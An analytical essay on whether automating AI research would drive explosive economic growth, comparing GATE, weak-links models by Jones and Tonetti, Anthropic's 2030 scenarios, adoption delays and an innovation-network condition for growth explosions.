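These results depend on the planner spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion, spread over several years, are less than 4 per cent of that. The planner spends this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is worth a lot. Two of the obstacles, investors' uncertainty and the uncaptured benefits of research, cut the initial spending only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output.

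Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but allowed that investors might see something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. Unlike the model's planner, real investors don't know in advance how much compute each task will take, and they could lose customers to competitors. If investment is far lower than in the model, automation is slower, and so is growth. GATE supports the claim that partial automation can be enough for very fast growth, but gives little reason to expect such growth by any particular date.

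GATE also can't show whether ordinary work matters more than research. It holds total factor productivity constant, and its authors state that it does not include AI taking over research. It covers spending on better chips and software, but not discoveries in medicine, materials or manufacturing. Most of Erdil and Barnett's answer is therefore built into the model as an assumption. The model doesn't test which jobs AI would take over first either, because its tasks are an abstract list in a fixed order that doesn't identify which are research and which are retail. The planner can change when AI takes over each task, but not the order.

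It treats AI research conservatively for the same reason. Software in the model can't improve by several powers of ten in a year unless the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 per cent, so a software-only explosion is impossible. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and thought its assumptions in effect ignored AI that works faster or better than people. The fast scenario on the website, meant to represent the 95th percentile, was much slower than the takeoff he considered most typical.

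The economist Ben Golub was more positive. He praised the model for taking bottlenecks seriously, which many technology leaders do not, and for separating software improvements from hardware improvements. His main criticism was that the model represents the relation between human and AI labour with a single fixed elasticity, so it misses cases where that relation reverses. An AI that does routine work today may make an experienced employee more valuable, but a later one may replace or supervise that employee.

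Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. In the model, training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, so the planner stops training new AI models once AI can do all of them. In reality, there would probably be valuable work that no person can do, and a reason to keep training AI for it. Epoch AI presents the results as consequences of the assumptions rather than as its own forecasts, and advises readers to rely on the general pattern more than the numbers.

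### When output is the wrong measure

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about growth, research may matter more for power. Suppose one country uses its AI for ordinary work and its economy grows by half, while a rival uses the same amount of AI for research on chips, cyber attacks and weapons. The rival could become stronger with hardly any increase in GDP. Governments that fear this have a reason to direct AI towards research first, regardless of what companies would earn from other uses. GDP also understates some of the benefits of research, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP.

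Another objection is that Erdil and Barnett leave out chip research when they ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress. They consider only the loop in which AI improves AI software, and expect a shortage of compute to stop it. But Forethought gave the chip technology loop better odds than the software loop, and much chip research happens at a few companies. AI could speed up that research without first taking over shops, schools and offices.

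Erdil and Barnett's partial answer is that AI could relieve a shortage of chips only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain as well. This is convincing for the number of chips, which depends on factories and power plants, but less so for their design, because a better idea can make the next generation more powerful without a larger factory. A model of chip research therefore needs to cover more than one lab, but it doesn't have to include the whole economy.

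### The order of automation in 2026

Erdil and Barnett's forecast about which jobs AI will automate first is easier to check than their claims about growth. The evidence from 2026 includes three mathematical proofs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *The Mathocalypse* by Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes OpenAI's release that month of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another proof made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, followed in November.

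AI's record on ordinary commercial work is more mixed. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 per cent.

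AI has therefore solved problems that defeated the world's best mathematicians while still failing at most of the freelance projects. This shows that AI will not simply do ordinary work first and research last, though Erdil and Barnett did not quite claim that it would. They listed proving theorems among the tasks for which abstract reasoning is enough. Mathematics is unusual among the sciences because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer, so success there is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do the whole job of a medical scientist.

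The Remote Labor Index partly supports them. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about 13 months shows that AI is getting better at general commercial work very quickly, so research may not stay ahead for long. But the index covers only remote work, and it measures what agents can do in a test, not how many clients have replaced freelancers with AI.

AI research is the most important case for choosing a model, and here the evidence goes against Erdil and Barnett. Chan and colleagues put AI's share of Anthropic's research at 26 per cent, and METR found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Both findings come from a time when AI had not yet taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, so AI's effect on research came first, as Davidson expected and Erdil and Barnett did not.

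Their forecast was about AI taking over research completely, and that hasn't happened at any lab. If the last quarter of AI research needs the same patience, judgement and teamwork as other jobs, AI might master both at about the same time. We can't tell from the two measures how close that is, since one counts a share of a company's work and the other a share of finished projects. If AI masters research a year before most office work, a lab could go through a large software acceleration in that year. If the gap is only a few weeks, broad automation could begin while the lab's acceleration is still under way, and a model that holds the rest of the economy fixed would soon be out of date.

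## Why fast AI research may leave the economy growing slowly

AI that could do most office work would not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Economists who expect modest growth often argue that production requires many interdependent tasks, and that AI will speed up only some of them.

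### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back all the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

An economy is less rigid than a shuttle because people can often substitute one thing for another. Even so, if the elasticity of substitution between two equally important inputs is 0.5, an unlimited supply of one only doubles output, as with a lab's chips and researchers.

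Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this to a whole economy. (Charles Jones is the economist who introduced the research equation.) They imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at a group of tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to four cases.

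| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of GDP | Output rises by a factor of (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| All but a twentieth | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free and unlimited software would thus make the United States only 1 to 6 per cent richer. For larger shares, the gain depends strongly on the elasticity σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but published estimates of similar elasticities run from well below one to above one, and above one the gain has no limit.

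The formula also assumes that the people and machines AI replaces stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks without loss, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ). At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 78 per cent instead of 19 per cent. A software engineer can't become a nurse in a few months, so 19 per cent is the better guide to a very fast takeoff and 78 per cent to a slow one.

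### A century of automation without acceleration

The argument entered the debate about AI largely through Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They built on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, its products get cheaper and its share of GDP tends to fall. Sectors that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share of spending. Growth then depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

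Rapid progress in computing has not led to rapid economic growth. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of US output. Average income has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

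In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy explains how so much automation could leave growth steady. Suppose inventing new technology involves many tasks, all of them necessary, and each takes 1 per cent more hours every year because the easy ideas have gone. If machines automate 1 per cent of the tasks each year and the people who did them move to the rest, every remaining task gets about 1 per cent more workers. This offsets the extra hours needed, so progress continues at the same rate. On this account, automation has been keeping growth from slowing down. Aghion and colleagues show that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research, as long as some essential steps stay slow.

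Jones and Tonetti tried to measure what past automation contributed. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one in successive years. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

In their model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at the same tasks. If firms had automated nothing more after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87 per cent less.

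The two economists call their way of measuring automation "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate given by ChatGPT, the machines' advantage in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The general finding that firms gain by moving work to things that improve quickly is more believable than any of the exact figures.

### Two simulated futures

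Jones and Tonetti used these estimates to simulate a future in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. In the first simulation, automation by AI follows the historical pattern in private business. US growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.

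In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presented a newer version, in which growth in this case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

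The fast simulation begins in 2020, and the real economy has grown much more slowly since then. The simulation therefore shows how weak links would delay an explosion in an economy whose machines improve very fast, but it is not a forecast for the present economy. Neither simulation includes a sudden change in AI capabilities, which a software acceleration at a lab might cause.

Jones expects the effects to be large eventually, with AI changing the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the simulations, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. But in the slow simulation, the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep doing 3 per cent of them for ever.

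### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 per cent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much faster AI progress than the slow simulation implies. They write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They still consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, but do not call it a forecast.

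The argument that growth may stay slow is a response to people at or close to the AI labs. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30 per cent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas ask readers to think about how rich people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Annual growth of 4.7 per cent would double income in that time. Growth of 16.6 per cent would raise it tenfold, and a hundredfold in 30 years. This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it tests them only against intuition. Several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates, though they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

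Moll and Imas grant that a textbook model can produce explosive growth if capital can replace workers, as in Hanson's model of machine intelligence. They argue that this would happen soon only if several conditions all held. AI would have to automate work quickly in every part of the economy. People would have to keep spending on what AI produces, even as they grew richer and could spend more on land or on services they want from another person. Firms would need customers for the extra output and a reason to invest. AI-driven cyber attacks would have to leave most of the gain intact, and automated research would have to make technology improve explosively.

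The last condition is stricter than necessary. In GATE, growth exceeds 20 per cent a year even though the model omits almost all of AI's effects on research outside computing. The argument depends mostly on the conditions about automation and spending, which are the ones that weak links affect directly.

Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Winning would show that the most extreme forecasts were wrong, but it would do little to confirm their own baseline, since they would also win if growth reached 12 per cent.

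### Anthropic's three scenarios

Moll and Imas support their view by pointing out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

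| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work within reach that people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of this use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
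| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI affects, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. Korinek and colleagues put the two inputs at 14 and 10 per cent in mid-2026, which gives 1.4 per cent. That share would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years to produce the extreme scenario, and nearly ninefold to produce the substantial one. Moll and Imas disagree with the optimists mostly about how plausible such a rise is.

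Faster research hardly matters in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme case, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because research still needs physical work that AI does not speed up, and new discoveries take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. They also take AI's future abilities as given, so if a software acceleration at a lab made AI capable of many more tasks, it would appear as an assumption in the first row of the table.

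Jones also helped write this paper, which finds a larger gain from AI than his other calculation did. That calculation found that unlimited productivity in cognitive work would raise output by 19 per cent. In the Anthropic paper, AI affects slightly less of the economy and only roughly doubles productivity where it is used, but output rises by 32 per cent. The paper uses a higher elasticity, 0.5 instead of 0.3, lets displaced workers look for other jobs, and allows investors to add 56 per cent to the capital stock. If investors responded less strongly to higher returns, the gain would fall to 21 per cent. Assumptions about workers and investment can therefore matter as much in weak-links models as assumptions about AI.

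In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 per cent of people who do cognitive work would be unemployed by 2030. A government might well respond by slowing adoption, which the model does not allow for. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could make growth faster.

Growth is lower in other models, even with very capable AI. In a RAND simulation, annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher when autonomous AI can completely replace workers than when AI only assists them. RAND calls this an upper bound, yet it is far below the growth rates in GATE.

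### Invention, application and adoption

Besides weak links in production, the time needed to apply and adopt AI can delay growth. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of applications and from their adoption. A lab might invent a better language model in a few months. Another company then has to turn it into a tool for hospitals, for example, and find out where it fails. The hospitals must decide whether to trust the tool, retrain their staff and change how they work. Faster invention does little to shorten these later stages, because they depend on how quickly people and organisations can change.

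People who expect the economy to grow slowly despite fast AI research cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor give institutions a central role in AI adoption, especially where mistakes can kill. Regulators, courts, insurers and professional bodies decide when an application is reliable enough to use. For medicine, AI Frontiers lists medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurance payment codes and state licensing boards, all of which can delay the use of a system that reads scans better than most radiologists. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a benefit in such delay, since gradual adoption lets people find failures while they are still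 small.

Driverless cars are an example. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California nevertheless barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

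The regulator determined the pace here despite the cars' good safety record, but it had reason to be cautious. The crash figures come from Waymo and average over mostly ordinary driving, so they are weak evidence about rare situations on fast roads. The cars were also still making mistakes that few human drivers would make. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the regulator and how much to the technology. Jones also uses driverless cars as an example of slow change, because the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

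AI might shorten some of these delays. AI Frontiers mentions that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals, which electricity could not do. Computers also spread in about 20 years, half the time electrification took. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* is more sceptical, and argues that even an economy in which AI systems mostly trade with one another would still have to deal with property, power grids and human judgements about risk. Regulators would also not have to grant permits sooner just because AI completed the applications faster.

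### When AI improves mainly at AI research

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way AI research could accelerate without output keeping pace. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the software loop. Broad capabilities may benefit from the loop's progress, but the loop does not depend on them.

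Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate condition for each. Let E be the elasticity of new discoveries to existing software, including the help that AI gives to research. AI research accelerates by itself if E is above one. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

E + z > 1

where z is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capabilities to software for each 1 per cent improvement in software. If each advance in software does less for broad capabilities than the one before, z is negative. With E at 1.2 and z at −0.3, for example, the sum is 0.9. Software then improves at an ever higher rate, while broad capabilities improve at an ever lower one.

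AI research could advance quickly while the economy grows slowly if AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A lab can test automatically whether a program runs faster, but there is no comparable test of whether a manager handled a dispute well, and useful data on such work may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this division is too simple. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so rapid progress there would affect the real economy, and some of it might later spread to other work. The steep rise in AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index is evidence that broad capabilities have been improving too.

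The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities also affects how a lab pays for its chips. Most customers outside the technology industry pay for broad capabilities. If only narrow capabilities accelerate, the lab's research costs could rise much faster than its sales, and the feedback loop in which revenue funds more research would be weak. An acceleration that needed more chips would then depend on investors willing to wait for returns.

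Such a period could still be dangerous even if output grew slowly. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the dangers sooner, because damage to one link can stop a whole chain. An AI superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP by his formula, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### What has reached the economy so far

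AI has changed software development more than most industries, so it is a good place to look for the gap between activity and output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

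At face value, 2.8 times as much coding went with 1.3 times as many releases, an elasticity of about a quarter. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and combine it with everything else. The comparison is rough because the 180 per cent increase in coding is the top of a range and a release can contain more or better features than before. But downloads are closer to what users value, and programs that nobody installs would add almost nothing to GDP.

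Surveys of firms show a similar gap. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent in total over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is close to Anthropic's modest scenario.

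Executives may not notice small gains, and most of those three years came before AI agents could do much useful work. The number of firms that use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau surveys from late 2025, which found that only 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when weighting firms by number of employees. They assume that people use AI for an even smaller share of the work it suits, because a firm that has adopted AI may use it for only a few tasks.

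These data count against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030. Anthropic's three scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027, so today's small effects fit both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one.

### Automating the slow links

The main reply to the weak-links argument is that firms will try to automate the slow tasks. As AI makes other work cheap, the tasks that still need people become relatively expensive, so anyone who can automate them stands to make a lot of money. Besiroglu expects investment and a vast amount of AI labour to go into automating these tasks. He adds that output could jump once the last of them is automated, because they would no longer limit the gains from higher productivity elsewhere.

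Clancy answers that firms had this incentive throughout the twentieth century. Wages rose and firms spent more and more on research to replace expensive workers, yet growth stayed at about 2 per cent. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did a small part of the work and required costly changes around them, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. Developers can also extend what AI does by adding compute, which they can buy much faster than a country can train engineers. In 2023 Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance that growth would rise at least tenfold for a decade or more once AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent.

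Besiroglu also argued that output could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. If displaced workers move freely to the remaining work, the formula gives a factor of 7 at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, 16 at an elasticity of 0.5, and 35 at the 0.61 that GATE uses. If those workers could not move at all, the factor at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity would be only 1.8. His range is therefore possible, but it requires fairly flexible production and very flexible workers. The speed of growth would depend on how quickly AI automated the three quarters of tasks it could do.

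Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones's model but expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. On that assumption, growth would be at least 30 per cent by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain, but most would not be human labour. This matters because an economy can build robots and power plants far faster than it can raise and train people.

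The post's weak point is its date. It cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but METR's tests cover only computer work. It also argues that robots now need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering, but few new ideas. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that forecasts of explosive growth tend to be vague about how cognitive progress would extend to physical jobs like these. They often assume that robotics mainly lacks intelligence, when it may depend just as much on real-world experiments.

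Some slow tasks would hold back only some kinds of takeoff. A school that insists on human teachers, for example, does not stop a robot from building a power plant. If people spent a growing share of their income on teachers, carers and live sport, measured GDP could grow slowly while the production of robots and chips grew very fast. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this difference because it treats every task as essential to total output. A modeller would need to know which slow tasks are needed to get a data centre working in order to forecast the supply of compute. Electrical work and planning permission are both needed, so they could hold back an AI lab as well as GDP.

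## A model that adds the loops together

The loops through a lab's software, chip design and the money that AI earns may each be too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could be strong enough. That is why Forethought, after giving odds for each loop, added up their values of r. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a sum is justified and what belongs in it. Davidson also wrote the compute-centric framework, and one of the colleagues, Anton Korinek, worked on Anthropic's scenarios. The paper's model contains software research, chip research and the wider economy, so a modeller can see how much each one contributes before deciding what to leave out.

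### From one technology to a network

The simplest case is a single technology that people improve. In the research equation, the technology improves r times as fast as the number of researchers grows. If that number rises by 1 per cent a year and r is 0.32, the technology improves by 0.32 per cent a year. Better technology doesn't produce more researchers, so the rate of improvement doesn't increase.

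Suppose two technologies each help with research on the other. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers test more ideas. Say a 1 per cent improvement in software eventually makes chips 0.5 per cent better, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips eventually makes software 0.8 per cent better, after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. A 1 per cent gain in software then leads to a further software gain of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 per cent. That leads to another 0.16 per cent, and so on, with the total gain in software approaching about 1.67 per cent. If the product of the two effects were above one, each round would be larger than the last and growth would be explosive, even if neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone. Davidson and colleagues call a set of research fields linked in this way an innovation network.

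Output adds another loop, because a richer economy can spend more on research. If labour earns 60 per cent of all income, a 1 per cent gain in general technology raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67 per cent, once firms have bought more equipment in response. With an r of 0.32, a 1 per cent increase in research effort therefore raises output by

0.32 / 0.6 = 0.53 per cent

If research needed only things that money can buy, the extra output could pay for 0.53 per cent more research. This loop roughly doubles the effect of any initial increase, but it is too weak to cause explosive growth.

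Even this overstates the strength of the loop in practice, because most research still needs people. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that doubling research spending doesn't necessarily buy twice as much research, since large budgets push up prices.

### Why replacing people closes the loop

Higher output can raise researchers' salaries and attract people from other jobs, but it doesn't create more people, and neither do better software and chips. As long as a task needs a person, progress cannot increase the total supply of labour that could do it.

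AI labour is different because progress can raise everything it depends on. The size of the AI workforce depends on how many chips there are, how good each chip is, and how much work the software gets out of it. Output pays for more chips, hardware research makes them better, and software research makes the programs more efficient.

One can test whether the loops are explosive together by supposing that the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent and adding up all the growth that eventually feeds back into it. In each sector, AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do.

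| Sector | How the gain enlarges the AI workforce | Eventual return, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | More output buys more chips | f |
| Software research | Each chip does more work | 1 × f |
| Hardware research | Each dollar buys better chips | 5 × f |
| General research | Higher productivity raises output, which buys more chips | 0.53 × f |

In production, adding 1 per cent more AI workers raises total labour input by f per cent. Output rises by less at first, because labour isn't the only input, but it rises by the full f per cent once firms have added equipment in proportion. In research, the effect of the extra effort depends on that field's r, which Davidson and colleagues set at about 1 for software and 5 for hardware. For general research, which makes the rest of the economy more productive, the figure is 0.53. This matches the figure for output financing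 research, because money can buy research done entirely by AI.

All four gains enlarge the same AI workforce, so they add up. Growth is explosive if

f_P + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_G > 1

where the letters stand for production, software research, hardware research and general research.

Two earlier models are special cases. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the general form of the condition becomes r > 1, as in the single-firm model with fixed chips. If AI does all production and nothing else, the sum is 1, which gives steady exponential growth, as in Hanson's economy of machine workers with technology held fixed.

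### What the condition implies

The table gives the sum for several patterns of automation.

| What AI does | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | Borderline |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Explosive |
| Half of production and half of general research, no AI or chip research | 0.77 | Not explosive |
| A fifth of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | Borderline |
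| 13% of the work in every sector | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 20% of the work in every sector | 1.51 | Explosive |

The 13 per cent threshold is surprisingly low, mainly because of hardware research, which supplies about two thirds of the total when AI does the same share of the work everywhere. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production. The factor in the paper is five, which fits the 13 per cent threshold that the column also gives. A factor of ten would lower the threshold to 8 per cent.

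The case with no AI research bears on Erdil and Barnett's argument for broad automation. In this case, even if AI did half of all production and half of general research, growth would not keep accelerating, but it could still be extremely fast. Suppose the population and the number of human researchers grow at the same rate. Human researchers would keep improving chips and software, and every improvement would enlarge the AI workforce. In the simple version of the model used here, growth would settle at about 15 times its old rate. Erdil and Barnett's forecast of growth at least ten times faster therefore doesn't require growth to keep accelerating.

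Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold, rather than changing suddenly there. According to Davidson and colleagues, AI would need to do only 8 per cent of tasks in every sector to double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the simple version of the model, growth is three to four times its old rate at 10 per cent and about nine times at 12 per cent. For forecasting how fast the economy will grow, this range may matter more than whether automation passes 13 per cent.

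Records from 2026 give a rough estimate of the present sum. In August AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, and the figures behind Anthropic's scenarios imply that people across the economy used AI for about 1.4 per cent of all work. Applying 26 per cent to software research and 1.4 per cent to the other three sectors gives a sum of 0.35. Both shares overstate how far AI has replaced people, since people still supervise the research and AI only assists with much of the other work. The least certain input is AI's share of chip research, which may use far more AI than the average industry. If AI did 10 per cent of chip research, the sum would be 0.78.

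### From six years to sixteen

The condition determines whether growth keeps accelerating, but not how soon the acceleration would be noticeable. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model with numbers fitted to recent AI progress. They measure the time until a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite in the equations. As in the single-firm models, some limit would prevent output from reaching that point, so the date mainly indicates when growth would become extremely fast.

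| Automation at the start of the simulation | Sum | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |

The case with the highest sum is not the fastest. This is probably because software already improves several-fold a year and a lab can use each improvement at once, while gains that pass through production have to wait for investment. An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, quotes Korinek as saying that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years", but the paper's own headline simulation takes twice as long.

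All these dates depend on a very high rate of investment. In the simulation, the economy invests about two thirds of its output, while the real world invests about a quarter. To reach two thirds at once, people would have to cut consumption from three quarters of output to one third, a fall of more than half. Very high returns would encourage some extra saving, but a cut that large is hard to imagine outside a war. At today's investment rate, the same output would add less than 40% as much capital as it does in the simulation, and the singularity would come later.

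The threshold would stay the same. An economy that always invests a quarter of its output has fewer chips than one that invests two thirds, but a 1 per cent rise in output still pays for 1 per cent more chips. Mistaken assumptions about saving therefore affect the threshold much less than they affect the six-year date.

The model also assumes that AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of everything else on the first day, and that these shares never change. Neither assumption is realistic. Labs are handing over research gradually, which delays the start. But once the AI workforce had grown a thousandfold, firms would surely use it for more than 5 per cent of their other work, and each additional task would strengthen the loops. These errors affect the date in opposite directions, so the net effect could go either way.

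### How much depends on the returns to software

For the choice between a single-firm and an economy-wide model, the most important number is r for software. The table compares several values.

| r for software | If AI does software research only, the share it must do | If AI does all software research, the share it must do in every other sector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not enough even at 100% | 7.7% |
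| 0.825 | Not enough even at 100% | 2.7% |
| 1 | Just over 100% | Any share above zero |
| 1.2 | 83% | None |
| 1.8 | 56% | None |

When r is below one, a lab can't sustain an explosion without outside help. At 1.2 or above, it can sustain one alone, even if people still do some of its research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use counts of published papers to estimate r for three kinds of AI software. Their central estimates are all above one, but they stress that the estimates are very uncertain and that the ranges include values below one. If the central estimates are right, the single-firm model is adequate for predicting whether AI progress will explode, and the economy only affects how fast the explosion is and how far it spreads.

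If r is slightly below one, the modeller may still not need to model the whole economy. With r at 0.825, AI that did all software research would also have to do just over 3.5 per cent of hardware research, so a model of the lab and the chip industry would be enough. The same kind of model was enough to address the objection that Erdil and Barnett had left chip research out.

The network model's figure of about 1 comes from an estimate based on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computing Stockfish needed each year between 2013 and 2024 to play at a given standard, and compared this with the amount of experiments its developers ran, counted in test games. Their best fit for r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above one is well within the margin of error.

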